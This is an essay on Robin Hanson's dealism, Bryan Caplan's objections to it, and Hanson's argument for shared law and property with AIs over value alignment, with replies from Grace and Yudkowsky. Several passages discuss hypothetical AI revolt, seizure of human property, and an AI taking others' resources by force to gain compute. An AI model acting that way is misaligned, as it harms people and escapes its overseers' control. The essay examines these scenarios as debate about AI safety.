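# Robin Hanson's dealism and the case for law over shared values in AI

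## What dealism says, and Bryan Caplan's objections

Dealism is the economist Robin Hanson's approach to policy discussions. People who argue over a tax, a charity's budget or a club's rules want different things, and Hanson thinks an outside adviser helps them most by finding deals that give them more of what they want. He treats whether a deal is morally right as a separate question. Hanson teaches at George Mason University, writes the blog Overcoming Bias, and came to economics from physics and the philosophy of science. He also favors bargains over shared ideals in his writing on the future, including his case for law, property and trade with AIs.

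Bryan Caplan, Hanson's friend and a fellow economist in his department, has argued against Hanson's position since 2009. Caplan leans libertarian and thinks some acts are wrong no matter how much other people would pay for them.

### Wants, advisers and the frontier

Hanson defined dealism in *Dealism, Futarchy, and Hypocrisy*, a 2017 post on Overcoming Bias. It probably appeared in the autumn, judging by its place in the blog's *Sitemap* for that year. Caplan was already attacking dealism by name in 2012.

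Dealism starts from revealed preference, the economist's practice of inferring what people want from what they do. In this view, morality is one want among several. People want to be moral and to be seen as moral, but they sometimes accept a little less morality to get more of the other things they want.

When such people have to choose a policy for an organisation, they talk and cite outside advice to persuade one another. Advice they all share can persuade them only if they believe that following it will get them more of what they want. So a shared adviser does well to point out policies nearer to the Pareto frontier, the economists' term for the set of outcomes in which nobody can get more of what they want without someone else getting less. Short of the frontier, some change would help at least one person without hurting anyone, but every move along it gives to some people and takes from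 others. Hanson calls this remaining part of the negotiation "zero-sum" and offers no rule for settling it.

Dealism is a claim about the demand for advice. Hanson argues that people who want deals that serve them will also want advisers who can find such deals. Readers often take dealism for a theory of ethics. One commenter on Econlib (2012), the economics site that hosted Caplan's blog, equated it with preference utilitarianism and placed the dispute in meta-ethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. Preference utilitarianism holds that giving everyone more of what they want is morally right, and Hanson writes that dealism makes no such claim. If a policy would cost a rich man a little and help his neighbours a lot, a preference utilitarian can tell him that he ought to accept it, whereas a dealist can only look for something the neighbours might offer him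 in return.

Contractarianism, the view that moral norms get their force from mutual agreement, is closer to dealism because it also starts from bargains. A reader asked under Hanson's post whether the two differ, and someone answered that dealism "does not make claims about morality; it is instead about wants," which fits the post.

### The case for efficiency

The argument predates the definition of dealism. Hanson and Caplan debated "Liberty vs. Efficiency" at George Mason on 14 April 2009, and Hanson published his whole case beforehand in *On Liberty vs. Efficiency*, on Overcoming Bias.

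Dealism starts with conflict, where people can fight, do nothing, or make a deal and enforce it. Deals are often too complicated for the parties to tell whether a given one would leave them better off than fighting. A neutral expert can help if they have earned a reputation for proposing deals that most or all parties should prefer to a fight. Hanson thinks economists already fill this role to some degree, and that efficiency, or cost-benefit analysis, lets them do it.

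Economists measure a deal's efficiency by estimating its dollar value to each person affected and adding up those values. A person's value for the deal is the most they would pay to have it or, if it would make them worse off, minus the least compensation they would need to accept it. Someone who would pay $50 for the deal values it at +$50, and someone who would need $40 to accept it values it at −$40. Hanson calls the deal good if the total is positive and bad otherwise.

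Take a policy worth +50 to Ana, +30 to Ben and −40 to Carla. The sum is +40, so the policy is efficient, but Carla would fight it. Cash can change that:

| | Value of the policy | Payment | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +50 | pays 28 | +22 |
| Ben | +30 | pays 17 | +13 |
| Carla | −40 | receives 45 | +5 |
| Total | +40 | 0 | +40 |

All three now gain. Payments like these are possible whenever the total is positive and making them costs little. Many other payments would also work, as long as Carla receives more than 40, Ana pays less than 50 and Ben pays less than 30. Choosing among them is the same zero-sum bargaining as before. The split also matters to the adviser because estimates can be wrong. If Carla's true loss is 46, for example, she ends up worse off. Hanson advises designing the payments to maximise the chance that everyone benefits. If the three estimates are equally uncertain,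 that means splitting the surplus evenly, at 13.33 each.

Such payments are often expensive to arrange, so Hanson proposes a "meta-deal" in which people adopt efficient policies consistently across many disputes and let the gains and losses even out. Suppose chance decides anew in each dispute who gets the +50, the +30 and the −40. After one dispute, a third of the people are behind. After 25, about 4 in 100 are, and after 100, fewer than 1 in 1,000. Hanson himself applies the law of large numbers to the economists' errors, which also tend to cancel out over many topics unless they are strongly correlated.

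Hanson says that if economists estimate fairly, the only people who could expect to lose from the meta-deal are those who know that policies repeatedly hurt them more than the economists think, but can't credibly tell them so. But it seems that people without such private information could expect to lose too. If Carla loses every dispute and is never compensated, she is down 4,000 after 100 disputes, even though every policy passed the test and nothing about her losses is private. The meta-deal needs either actual payments to losers or losses that fall on different people over time, and people who are poor or few in number have some reason to doubt that they will get either.

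Hanson worries more about partisan advisers. Economists may, knowingly or not, favour some people over others in their estimates. Standard models, explicit statistics and suspicious referees limit this, but Hanson admits that partisanship still pervades the profession. He advises trusting economists most where they agree and where the topic is far from politics.

Dealism treats liberty as a rule of thumb. Hanson guesses that the one of two proposed deals with less government tends to be more efficient, though not always, because governments can solve real coordination problems. He refuses to treat liberty as a cause for which good people should fight bad ones. If everyone thought an act was right, and wanted what is right strongly enough, the act would also be efficient, so what is right and what is efficient differ only when some people do not want what is right.

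### The Nazis and the cannibal

Caplan's opening statement for the other side, *The Common Sense Case for Liberty*, uses extreme cases. In one, six trillion Nazis would each pay $1 for the Holocaust to happen, and six million Jews would each pay $100,000 to prevent it. The Nazis would pay $6 trillion in total and the victims $600 billion, so the Holocaust creates a surplus of $5.4 trillion. In another, the world contains only a millionaire cannibal, a slave trader and 10,000 penniless orphan slaves. The trader likes money and has no use for the slaves, so the efficient outcome is for the cannibal to buy all the orphans and eat them. Cases like these usually make people back away from a theory. By Caplan's account, Hanson accepts the results, and his only defence is that an adviser helps people get what they want.

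Hanson's post gives that defence at more length by separating two roles. As one person among many, Hanson will choose sides and may join a fight, even one for liberty, but he thinks it out of place, as an adviser, to tell people that they should want something else. Caplan answers that this adviser, faced with these two worlds, would still advise genocide and cannibalism.

The totals depend on how one measures the victims' side. Caplan counts what the victims would pay to stop the killing, which reflects what they own, and the orphans own nothing. Hanson's written definition counts the compensation they would need to accept it. The Nazis' $6 trillion is $1 million for each of six million victims, so the total turns negative if the victims would on average demand more than that to accept death. A single victim whom no payment could satisfy would block the policy, however many Nazis favored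 it. But Hanson's definition gives these results only if the status quo is one in which the victims live. If the killing is already the settled course, his definition counts what the victims could pay to change it, which is Caplan's number.

The 2017 definition, which uses the Pareto frontier, protects the victims better than the sum does. Killing people without compensation is not an improvement for everyone, whatever the total, and the victims would never agree to it. But in Hanson's account the alternative to a deal is always fighting, and people who would lose the fight have little to bargain with. This problem is worse if one party is an AI far stronger than any human.

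Caplan starts with specific cases and derives general rules from them. He thinks it would be wrong to walk over and punch Hanson, and probably wrong to punch anyone in the room, but fine if Hanson had agreed to a boxing match. From such cases, he concludes that using violence or taking property without consent is normally wrong, though good reasons can justify exceptions. Economics then helps check whether a proposed reason holds up, such as whether a tariff would save the economy.

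Caplan (2009) challenged Hanson again that October, just after Hanson had warned against easy moral confidence about distant societies and future technologies. Caplan asked why someone so humble about facts was so sure of one moral principle. Hanson replied in the comments, "I don't mean to be very confident in the general rule". He was merely less confident in most intuitions about specific cases, because those cases are usually hypothetical and far from anything the person judging them has lived through. This is probably the deepest point in their exchange. Six trillion Nazis are remote from experience, but a punch in a lecture room isn't. Hanson's comment allows some trust in intuitions about concrete situations of that kind, and Caplan can base a good deal of his argument on them.

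In a comment under the GMU Econ Society's *Caplan Vs. Hanson Debate* (2009) announcement, Hanson said he had heard that the audience favored liberty over efficiency by 42 to 10 before the debate and 25 to 20 after it. Efficiency's share rose from 19% to 44%, though liberty still won. The crowd was small, and seven fewer people voted the second time.

### Does anyone buy the deals?

Three years later, in *The Deal Delusion* (Econlib, 2012), Caplan raised a different objection. Hanson had written that a "morals view" of economic advice suits people who think in broad abstractions, while a "deals view" suits those with a technical bent who think about particular conflicts and precise plans. Caplan replied that dealism is itself so abstract that Hanson overlooks how people behave.

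Caplan's first objection was that Hanson had spent decades proposing unconventional deals and, as far as Caplan knew, nobody had adopted one or come close. He also said Hanson hadn't tried very hard to sell them, since Hanson kept criticising the conventional attitudes of potential buyers, which no estate agent would do.

Caplan's next objection was that people often have better ways than deals to get what they want, including persuasion, moralizing, trickery and bullying. What works best depends on the person and the situation. Catholics would be baffled if the Pope offered them a bargain in exchange for avoiding abortion, but millions listen when he calls abortion wrong. Offering money to an angry drunk in a bar will probably make him angrier, and a profuse apology works better. A dealist could answer that exchanging an apology for peace is also a deal. That may be so, but if "deal" is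 defined that broadly, it no longer refers to anything economists are especially good at. Hanson has a better answer on bullying, because in 2009 he promised only deals that are better than fighting. Someone who expects to do well in a fight will hold out for a deal that is at least as good.

Caplan ended by suggesting that dealism is itself a moral view. According to him, Hanson thinks it right to keep agreements, wrong to fight someone who offers a reasonable deal, and above all wrong to be conventional and stubborn. Hanson's 2009 post gives this some support, since it calls the neutral adviser's role "noble" and counts everyone's dollars equally, a choice that needs defending. The 2017 definition avoids that choice, because finding the frontier doesn't require weighing one person against another. A moral motive for doing the work also doesn't change its content, since someone who admires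 honest brokers can still offer clients only information about what would get them more of what they want.

According to Caplan, Hanson's reply granted much of this critique, though Caplan does not list which points. In the passage quoted on Econlib, Hanson offered to bet that at least 25% of economists would say their policy advice is best described as helping groups find and make deals, rather than as arguing for the morality of actions or as showing off. Caplan thought the figure would be more like 80%, but only because Hanson had left out the popular answers. If "social welfare" and "smart partisanship" were added, Caplan expected 20% to choose deals, 50% social welfare and 5% morals. Neither man cited a survey to support his guesses.

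Caplan also decided he should not have called Hanson's record an "abysmal failure". In a further post on Econlib (2012), he praised Hanson for discovering important truths and argued that by a dealist standard nearly every admired scholar fails, while someone like Jonathan Gruber, an architect of Obamacare, succeeds. He took this as an argument against dealism. But Caplan reads more into dealism than Hanson put there, because a view about the purpose of policy advice need not also be a standard for judging scholars.

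The lack of demand is the harder problem, and Hanson's own explanation makes it worse. Hanson counts futarchy, his proposal for government by betting markets, as dealism in practice. A polity settles on an explicit measure of the outcomes it wants, and betting markets then pick the policies that traders expect to raise it. In the 2017 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson conceded that futarchy faces a very strong objection, which is that people would rather have a government that leaves room for hypocrisy. They like to pretend to want some things while wanting others, and debates that mix values with facts make this easy. Hanson extends the point to dealism, because talking about policy mainly in moral terms lets people appear to care mainly about morality.

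By revealed preference, people who keep choosing moralizing debate want it, and an adviser committed to serving their wants cannot tell them to want something else. Hanson supposes that they also want good advice in private. They may pretend to listen to pundits while acting on what hard-headed economists tell them, or listen to economists who only sound soft-headed. That would make dealism truer than most people care to admit. But Hanson gives no evidence that this happens, and if it happened often, one would expect Caplan to have counted more than zero adopted proposals.

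Caplan concluded on Econlib in 2015 that Hanson fails at making deals but excels at moral argument. Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in hope of later revival, works by showing that the usual moral attitude is indefensible. Caplan estimated that such arguments had changed the convictions of hundreds of people. One of them, Fabio Rojas, wrote in the comments that he had thought betting on violent events such as terrorism was reprehensible, but after hearing Hanson he came to find such markets permissible and even praiseworthy.

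### Peter McCluskey's moral version

Hanson declines to treat dealism as a full moral system, but others have done so. In September 2017, apparently shortly before Hanson's definition appeared, Peter McCluskey used the name for such a system on the blog Bayesian Investor. McCluskey expected his system to be close to Hanson's views but had found no well-organised account of them.

In this version, morality consists of rules and agreements, especially those that can apply to everyone. McCluskey calls contractarianism the nearest mainstream view, but wants to cover more kinds of agent and depend less on where the parties start. A deal can be informal, such as the tacit understanding between a cat that shows affection and the person who strokes it, or a mutual readiness to behave well when nobody is looking. McCluskey mainly argues that most moral systems explain either why morality is good for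 the world or why an individual should follow it, but seldom both. Broad deals do both, because people adopt them only if they are mostly good, and nearly everyone has an incentive to join. McCluskey expects that as people find wider agreements, the results will approach what utilitarians want without requiring as much altruism.

A moral system has to answer questions that Hanson's adviser can ignore, most obviously about slavery. Asked whether dealism endorses slavery under some conditions, McCluskey answers "Sort of." He argues that if slaves in 1800 had too little influence to bargain for their freedom, dealism offered no workable way to abolish slavery then, but neither did any other system that lacked a convincing reason to be moral. He points out that many Americans with no stake in slavery helped subvert the laws on runaways, which suggests that they valued more universal rules, and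 he argues that the cost of runaways reduced support for slavery. A commenter objected that England had few slaves and no fugitives, yet banned the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in the Empire in 1833. McCluskey conceded that he did not understand England's reasons well. He also doesn't address whether slavery was wrong in 1800 when he argues that nobody was in a position to stop it.

Animals and distant generations fare little better. People have few cooperative dealings with pigs, and almost none with people who will live millions of years from now, so McCluskey finds only "tiny incentives" to include them. He counts the theory's ability to predict how people behave in its favour, since cruelty to cats upsets far more people than cruelty to pigs does. This is plausible as a description, but it leaves a gap as a guide to conduct. Another commenter objected that dealism would seem to allow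 people to torture animals for fun, because the animals "cannot strike back". McCluskey didn't address the animals in his reply, and predicted only that effective altruists, the movement of people who try to do the most good they can, would keep working out compromises between several moral systems.

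## Hanson's case for law, property and trade with AIs

Value alignment means building AI systems whose goals match what people want or ought to want. Its advocates fear that a highly capable system with different goals would pursue those goals even if this harmed people, and that people could no longer stop it.

Hanson wants people and AIs to share a law that both can accept, and expects people to do well under it even if the AIs' values differ from their own. He made this case in "Prefer Law to Values", which Richard Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* (2023) dates to 10 October 2009, six months after the liberty debate with Caplan. Hanson had just attended a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots, his word for AIs of all kinds, must have the right values. Most of his own students wanted robots that were weak, stupid and easy to kill. He thought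 both groups had overlooked what makes others good to live with.

### A country to live in and a country to retire to

If you had to leave your country and pick another, Hanson expects you would want one where your skills earned good pay, good products were cheap, and theft and violence were kept in check. He doubts that you would look for a country whose people were short and sickly, or study how its citizens answer questions about their values.

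He applies the same test to immigrants. He thinks natives do best with capable, law-abiding newcomers, whose tastes matter only a little. Newcomers who share your love of hiking trails will crowd them, while those who share your taste in food will help keep your favourites in the shops. Hanson accepts that many immigrants in a democracy might vote to overturn the law you prosper under, and that very unhappy ones might revolt. Voting could be a large exception for AIs, because software is easy to copy and AI voters could soon outnumber human ones.

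Hanson separates two eras. In the first, robots are not vastly more capable than people, and he wants them to be as capable as possible because they will be partners in trade. Robots and people need law that settles disputes well enough that neither side turns to predation or revolution. People needn't care much what robots want if robots get it mainly by trading.

Once robots are far more capable, people will have few skills to sell. Hanson compares this to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree lives on savings and mostly needs the locals to respect property. He expects humanity's "retirement income" to buy a comfortable but not central place in a very rich world.

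Retirees are more vulnerable than workers, since nobody loses their labour if they come to harm. As a safeguard, Hanson wants robots to keep the peace with people through the same law they use among themselves. If a separate law covered only dealings with humans, robots could scrap it without affecting their dealings with each other. Under a shared law, a robot that owns land and borrows against it relies on the same courts and titles as its human neighbour. If a coalition voids the neighbour's title, every weaker robot has reason to fear for its own title.

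Hanson came close to saying this in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), where he wrote that a first violent seizure of property is hard to coordinate and might make later ones easier, including seizures from the original rebels. The safeguard works only if robots can't easily agree to make an exception and take property from humans alone.

### Three reasons to fear foreigners

Hanson returned to the question in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, probably in 2010, in reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had warned that an AI with the wrong values would bring disaster by human standards, even if those values were not hostile. He did not expect humans to survive in the long run if a powerful system cared about scientific progress and was neutral about human existence. Hanson saw this as "an unhealthy obsession with foreigner values" and listed the reasons people fear foreigners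 of any kind.

Early humans had reason to fear strangers, because they could keep the peace only with people they knew. Killing an unexpected stranger on sight was probably the safest course. Trade, contracts, law and treaties have since let people live at peace with others who look and act differently. These methods require some similarity, since each side has to know what behaviour to expect from the other and speak a language the other can translate. Hanson says they don't require shared values.

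Someone a century ago who loved working with horses could reasonably expect cars to lower their wages. The horses did far worse, because most could not earn enough to cover the cost of keeping them. Another fear is that richer people will outbid you. For many purchases only your own income matters, but sea views are scarce and other people want them too. Differing values help here, since a rich neighbour who prefers mountains won't bid against you for a house on the coast.

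Hanson grants that war and theft still happen and that their long decline might not continue. But he credits the decline to better ways of making commitments and monitoring important acts, and gives little credit to empathy or similarity. He would therefore put more effort into large-scale coordination.

Of the three fears, only the fear of strangers depends mainly on differing values, and Hanson thinks it has little relevance in the modern world. Chalmers's neutral AI raises the other two, because it could outbid people for the land they live on or steal it. Hanson's answer to theft depends on whether the law can stop an AI that powerful.

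Readers took him to mean that values were irrelevant, so he added a note on 6 April. He wasn't saying that people had nothing to fear from robots, "nor that their values make no difference". His complaint was that comparing values overall distracts people from more useful precautions, and he recommended two:

- People and robots should live intermingled, so that many natural alliances include both. If the two groups own firms together, for example, a quarrel between firms will have humans and robots on each side.
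- Both groups should use the same or similar institutions, with as few formal differences in treatment as possible.

The second precaution would presumably let AIs own property and make contracts. In Quillette, Hanson also argued against enslaving AIs that could plausibly resent it, because a slave revolt could be very destructive. He thinks freeing them would cost their owners little. AIs are easy to copy, so competition among them should push their wages down to roughly what it costs to run them. If an AI earns $1.02 an hour and costs $1.00 an hour to run, its owner would lose only two cents an hour by freeing it. On these assumptions, people will have to live on other assets, such as land, energy, hardware and patents.

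### What savings would buy

Another worry, separate from being outbid for a sea view, is that humans might die out. Hanson answers that interest rates have long been high and typical wages are far above subsistence, so modest savings today, with secure property rights later, could support many descendants. He doesn't work through any figures, though the arithmetic is simple.

Suppose a woman's savings grow 5% a year after inflation, while the economy grows 10% a year. Over 50 years, her savings multiply by 1.05^50, or about 11.5, and the economy multiplies by 1.10^50, or about 117. Her share of the economy falls to 11.5/117, or about a tenth, of what it was.

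How this affects her depends on prices. In the table, a year's food has an assumed price of $5,000 throughout, because producers can make more of it. A seaside plot starts at $50,000 and rises in price with the economy, because the supply of coast is fixed.

| | At the start | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Her savings | $100,000 | $1,147,000 |
| Price of a year's food | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Years of food she can buy | 20 | 229 |
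| Price of a seaside plot | $50,000 | $5,870,000 |
| Seaside plots she can buy | 2 | 0.2 |

She can now afford plenty of food but can no longer afford a place on the coast. She can likewise still afford whatever else the economy can produce in quantity, such as clothes, medicines and entertainment, but she is less able to buy scarce things that richer bidders also want.

Some necessities could end up in the scarce group. Food, for example, takes land and energy, and AIs may want both. If the price of food rose 5% a year, she could buy no more than at the start, and if the price grew as fast as the economy, her savings would cover only two years. The property argument therefore depends on necessities being cheap as well as on titles being secure.

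Hanson's growth forecast is far steeper than 10%. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critique written after Hanson responded to the alarm over ChatGPT in *AI risk, again* (2023), quotes the forecast at length. Hanson expected the economy to go through a transition of roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries, then double every few months, compared with every fifteen years now. An economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year. Savings that grow only 5% would lose more than nine-tenths of their share in that year. To keep up, savers would have to own part of whatever was growing.

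In Quillette, Hanson divides the world into AIs, those who own AIs or the things AIs need, and everyone else. He puts almost everyone alive today in the last group and expects its share of wealth to fall. If the change came suddenly, most humans might starve without enough charity. He suggests that individuals or benefactors buy insurance that pays out only if AI suddenly takes most jobs, backed by a global portfolio of the assets that would then be valuable. He prefers this to a basic income paid for by local taxes, since AI activity might cluster in a few places. But people without savings would need someone else to buy their policies, and the policies would be worthless unless courts still made insurers pay.

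### How this fits with dealism

Neither post contains the word "dealism", which Hanson defined years later, and he doesn't seem to have connected the two arguments in his later writing on AI. The link is a reconstruction, but a natural one, because Hanson takes robots' wants as given, just as a dealist takes people's, and expects both sides to do better by trading than by fighting. The purpose of the shared law is to enforce their deals.

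Dealism supports trading with AIs whose values differ from ours, but it can't show that people should care less about those values. Many people want the future to share their values, and Hanson conceded in 2009 that someone might care directly about the values of others. A dealist adviser would ask such people how much they would give up for a future closer to their ideals and look for a deal that delivers it, rather than telling them to stop caring.

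### The 2023 restatement

Hanson restated the case for law most fully in the April 2023 essay for Quillette. He thought the most likely future was "lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply many competing AIs, and law and competition push those organisations to make their AIs behave. He compared the danger of an AI revolt to the danger that working adults will kill all the retirees and take their property, which they could do now but don't. Hanson says economists explain such restraint mainly by the threat of legal punishment and social disapproval, and only secondarily by altruism or morality. If so, AIs without human kindness could be restrained in the same way.

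The comparison leaves out some of what protects retirees. Most workers expect to retire one day, so a rule that let them rob the old would eventually hurt the workers too. AIs won't become human, so they lack this reason to protect human property. Many retirees also have working children who would defend them, and it is less clear who would defend humanity as a whole.

Hanson would rely on property, contract and liability law rather than new rules about AI. He was open to extending liability, perhaps with compulsory insurance, where an AI's failure might hurt outsiders more than its maker. But Reason (2023) quotes him saying that "now is not the time to regulate" AI, because nobody yet knows much about how future systems will fail.

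### AIs as descendants

That same April, in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson argued that people were never going to have descendants who shared their values. Human cultures are very malleable and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and he expected that pace to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. People alive today might therefore live alongside human descendants who are more powerful than they are and have very different values. He asked why the same drift should be so much worse in machines.

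This weakens his retirement argument, because if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at current rates, respect for old property titles may not last either. Hanson admits this, calling the hope that older minds could live peacefully off their investments "far from assured".

By August he was giving a different reason not to worry about AI. *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) calls AIs "literally our descendants". Hanson uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of people and their descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He argues that AIs learn from people to value things like friendship, music, law and liberty, and will tend to pass these values on to the AIs they help build. He compares fearing AIs as rivals to banning all space travel because the settlers might one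 day outnumber the people on Earth.

He adds that fighting one's descendants because they are strange is an evolutionary mistake. Here Hanson is no longer acting as a dealist, because he is telling people what they should want. And even if natural selection favours people who indulge their descendants, that isn't a reason for someone who wants to survive, or wants human children to inherit the world, to want something else.

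In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, Hanson objects to strong controls meant to keep digital minds servile and their cultures close to the dominant human one. He says such control "looks a lot like slavery", and he considers the dominant culture too unstable and maladaptive to be worth imposing on them. So he now defends the drift in AIs' values, whereas in 2009 he mainly asked people to tolerate differences.

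### The 2026 post

Hanson's 2026 post *This Time Is Always Different* mostly argues against pausing AI development. He says that regions that blocked big changes have on average done badly, so he wants concrete reasons to think this change is unusually dangerous. He rejects the claims that AIs are an alien species, that they will merge into a single agent and that their effects can't be forecast. He doesn't think other supposed differences, such as greater speed or lost jobs, set AI apart from earlier upheavals, most of which were also unprecedented in some way. He also thinks that a committee able to pause AI worldwide would be frighteningly powerful and would probably never lift the pause, and that people would learn little about AI while it lasted. One commenter replied that Hanson's evidence comes from regions that held back while others went ahead, so it is a poor guide to a global pause.

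Another commenter wrote that Hanson seemed to have changed his mind about advanced AI, which he had once thought was decades if not centuries away. Hanson answered, "I said nothing about timescales here," and the post contains no forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. The commenter may have got that impression from Hanson's statement that AIs "are now inheriting our cultural values". But Hanson was already calling AIs descendants in August 2023, when he thought they were at least decades away from replacing humans in most job tasks, so the post doesn't show that he has changed that estimate.

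Hanson's case for law has changed more in emphasis than in content. He still supports job-loss insurance and some use of liability, but he doesn't repeat the argument about shared law and secure property. He now expects AIs to win conflicts with people, and he takes comfort in what they inherit, including "a degree of respect for if not obedience to ancestors". In April 2023 he had said that punishment and disapproval mattered more than ingrained morality. If people's safety depends even partly on AIs' respect for them, it depends partly on AIs' values, and Hanson has conceded something to the advocates of alignment.

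Hanson allows that AIs might kill their ancestors but calls this "hardly something to expect". He explained in the comments that expecting an event means giving it a chance above 50%, so the phrase is compatible with a serious risk. He had told Hanania in 2023 that the chance was below 1%, but he was referring only to a fast AI takeoff that ends the world.

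## Why alignment writers say values come first

By 2026 Hanson was relying partly on AIs to respect their ancestors. His critics doubt that AIs will respect anyone unless their makers work out how to make them do so. They think an AI that cared about people would give humans far more than a law-abiding stranger would, though they don't object to law as such. Some also think that AIs could obey every law and still create a future that contains nothing of value.

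### Trade and care

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, answered Hanson's 2009 post by separating two things that people call shared values. Two people who both love chocolate share a taste, but each wants it for himself. Grace agrees with Hanson that sharing tastes hardly matters, but advocates of alignment want an AI that wants you to have the chocolate.

Grace thinks such an AI would, in principle, be far better than one that merely trades. She compares what you gain from trading with the world economy to what you would gain if the world economy wanted above all to please you. If people owned 1% of the world's wealth and AIs owned the rest, indifferent AIs that respected property would leave people with whatever their 1% could buy. AIs that cared about people might spend much of the other 99% on them too.

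Even so, Grace mostly sides with Hanson, because people can't easily tell what a much smarter mind values. You can predict that a grandmaster will beat you at chess, but not which moves they will play. Likewise, you might know an AI's goal without foreseeing how it will pursue it. Grace imagines an AI whose makers ask it only to answer a hard mathematical question. The AI takes other people's resources by force to get more computing power. Its makers could prevent this by giving it all their other values or by restricting what it may do.

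Outsiders can check whether someone followed a rule more easily than whether he acted on good values. If a utilitarian pushes someone in front of a train, you would have to redo all his calculations to learn whether he did it for the greater good, but anyone can see that he broke a rule against pushing people. Grace points out that people already treat companies this way. It is hard to find out whether a firm gave its staff proper toilet breaks, and almost impossible to find out whether its policy on breaks is the best one by everybody's values.

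Grace adds that most people will not build the AI. For a programmer, giving it human values may be the best protection, but everyone else has to trust the programmer. Her conclusion therefore depends on whether everyone else still has a say. If one AI were to control everything almost at once, she would concentrate on values. If AIs improve quickly but in steps, and none outgrows human society for a long time, she expects rules to matter more. In another post, *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Grace wrote that she had first expected law to fail against much stronger AIs but had changed her mind "somewhat".

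Grace's argument about checking is a good reason for the public to demand rules. But if a developer can achieve care, the argument doesn't make it less valuable to people.

### Can makers build in one without the other?

A commenter on Hanson's 2009 post asked why makers who could build robots to value obeying the law would stop there, when they could presumably also instil other values, such as non-violence. Conversely, makers who can't instil any values can't instil respect for law either.

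One answer is that obedience to the law may be easier to specify than care. An AI that cares about you has to know when you would rather have help and when you would rather struggle on alone, whereas an AI that obeys the law mostly has to know what to leave alone. But a rule against using or altering anything you don't own, read literally, would forbid an AI to run a fan, because the fan moves air that belongs to someone else or to nobody. Courts handle such cases by asking what is reasonable, and a judge's sense of what is reasonable draws on human values. Obeying the law well is probably easier to specify than caring well, but an AI would still need a good grasp of what people mind.

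Hanson gave a better answer in 2023, when he argued that fear of punishment could restrain AIs that lack human kindness. In Daniel Filan's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Guive Assadi makes a similar case and offers some evidence that respect for property doesn't depend on inborn values. Hunter-gatherers, he says, mostly lack property rights in the modern sense. If a good hunter refuses to share his kills, the others ridicule and shun him, and if he still refuses, they will typically kill him. If people with that history could learn to respect modern property rights, their institutions are probably much of the reason.

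Incentives still depend on what an AI wants. Assadi would give property rights only to AIs with lasting and fairly consistent goals. An AI that cared only about finishing today's task would have little reason to fear a fine next year. Assadi also suggests that AIs might want to retire, which would give them a reason to protect other retirees' property, though his case doesn't depend on this. Filan replies that someone building an AI to work would prefer one that didn't want to retire. So even under Hanson's kind of law, makers would have to get some values right, though far fewer than if they relied on AIs caring about people.

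The commenter's objection therefore shows that developers needn't choose between law and care, though not that law is as hard to build in as care. Hanson complained in 2010 that comparing values distracts people from more useful precautions, which is a reason to spend less effort on values but hardly a reason to spend none.

### A lawful future with little of worth in it

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make powerful AI safe, and used to write on Overcoming Bias. In *Value is Fragile* (29 January 2009), he argued that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless its goals come in detail from human morals, including the standards by which people revise those morals. He was happy to imagine a galaxy full of strange beings with incomprehensible pursuits, but he thought it would exist only if something that valued such a galaxy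 worked to create it.

Yudkowsky argues that human value has many parts and that losing just one could ruin the whole. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might replay one excellent experience forever. Another might enjoy the feeling of making discoveries without making any. A third might make real discoveries but have no consciousness, so nobody would enjoy them.

An example with invented numbers shows how much one missing part of human values can matter. Suppose a mind has 10,000 days to fill. The best possible day scores 100, and many other good days score 60 each. For a person who gets bored, each repeat of a day is worth half as much as the time before, so repeating the best day is worth just under 200 in total, while 10,000 different good days are worth 600,000. A mind that lacks only boredom scores every repeat at the full 100, so it chooses the best day 10,000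 times, for a total of 1,000,000 by its own standard. By the person's standard, that choice is worth about 1/3,000 as much as 10,000 different good days. If neither could repeat a day, they would choose the same days.

Joe Carlsmith, who writes philosophical essays about AI, calls the general version of this argument "extremal Goodhart". Two measures of value may agree across the options people can normally reach. A very powerful mind searches a much larger range, and the option that scores highest on a slightly wrong measure may score no better on the right one than a random option would. Carlsmith says the argument isn't conclusive, because someone would still have to explain when and why the two measures diverge. He has since given some exceptions. Someone who wanted at least one paperclip might be quite happy with the ideal world of an AI that wanted as many as possible, though the AI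 wouldn't be happy with that person's ideal world. An AI that cared a little about people's wishes could also leave them fairly satisfied, as long as those wishes didn't take too many resources.

AIs could obey the law and still, in Yudkowsky's view, destroy nearly everything the future could have held. They might honour every human title deed, claim the empty galaxies and turn them into paperclips. The law would have worked as Hanson intends, and the human retirees would be comfortable.

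Hanson commented under the post that he had considered all of Yudkowsky's arguments and still disagreed with this conclusion. He asked whether the universe was terribly lucky to produce human-like values if good values are so rare. Yudkowsky replied that people find evolution's path lucky because they judge it by the values it gave them. This reply answers the question about luck but gives other creatures no reason to prefer human values to their own. Yudkowsky accepts that and thinks people should act on their own values anyway.

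Hanson is less attached to his values. Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases a later conversation in which Hanson pressed Grace on exactly how the future should resemble the present. You might accept losing a song if hip hop survives, losing hip hop if music survives, and losing music if people still enjoy something complex and skilful. Hanson saw no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answered that you have a reason to preserve whatever you do value.

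Grace worried most about a future in which numbers in a ledger went up and nobody experienced anything. Hanson suggested that makers could add experience to AIs cheaply if customers wanted it, and guessed that people would pay at least 5% more for a cook or chauffeur that had it. She doubted that anyone could simply add conscious joy, and thought that some customers might prefer servants without it. If she is right about the customers, the market won't supply the experience she wants to preserve. Hanson also called the paperclip future a cartoonish extreme that no plausible evolution would favour.

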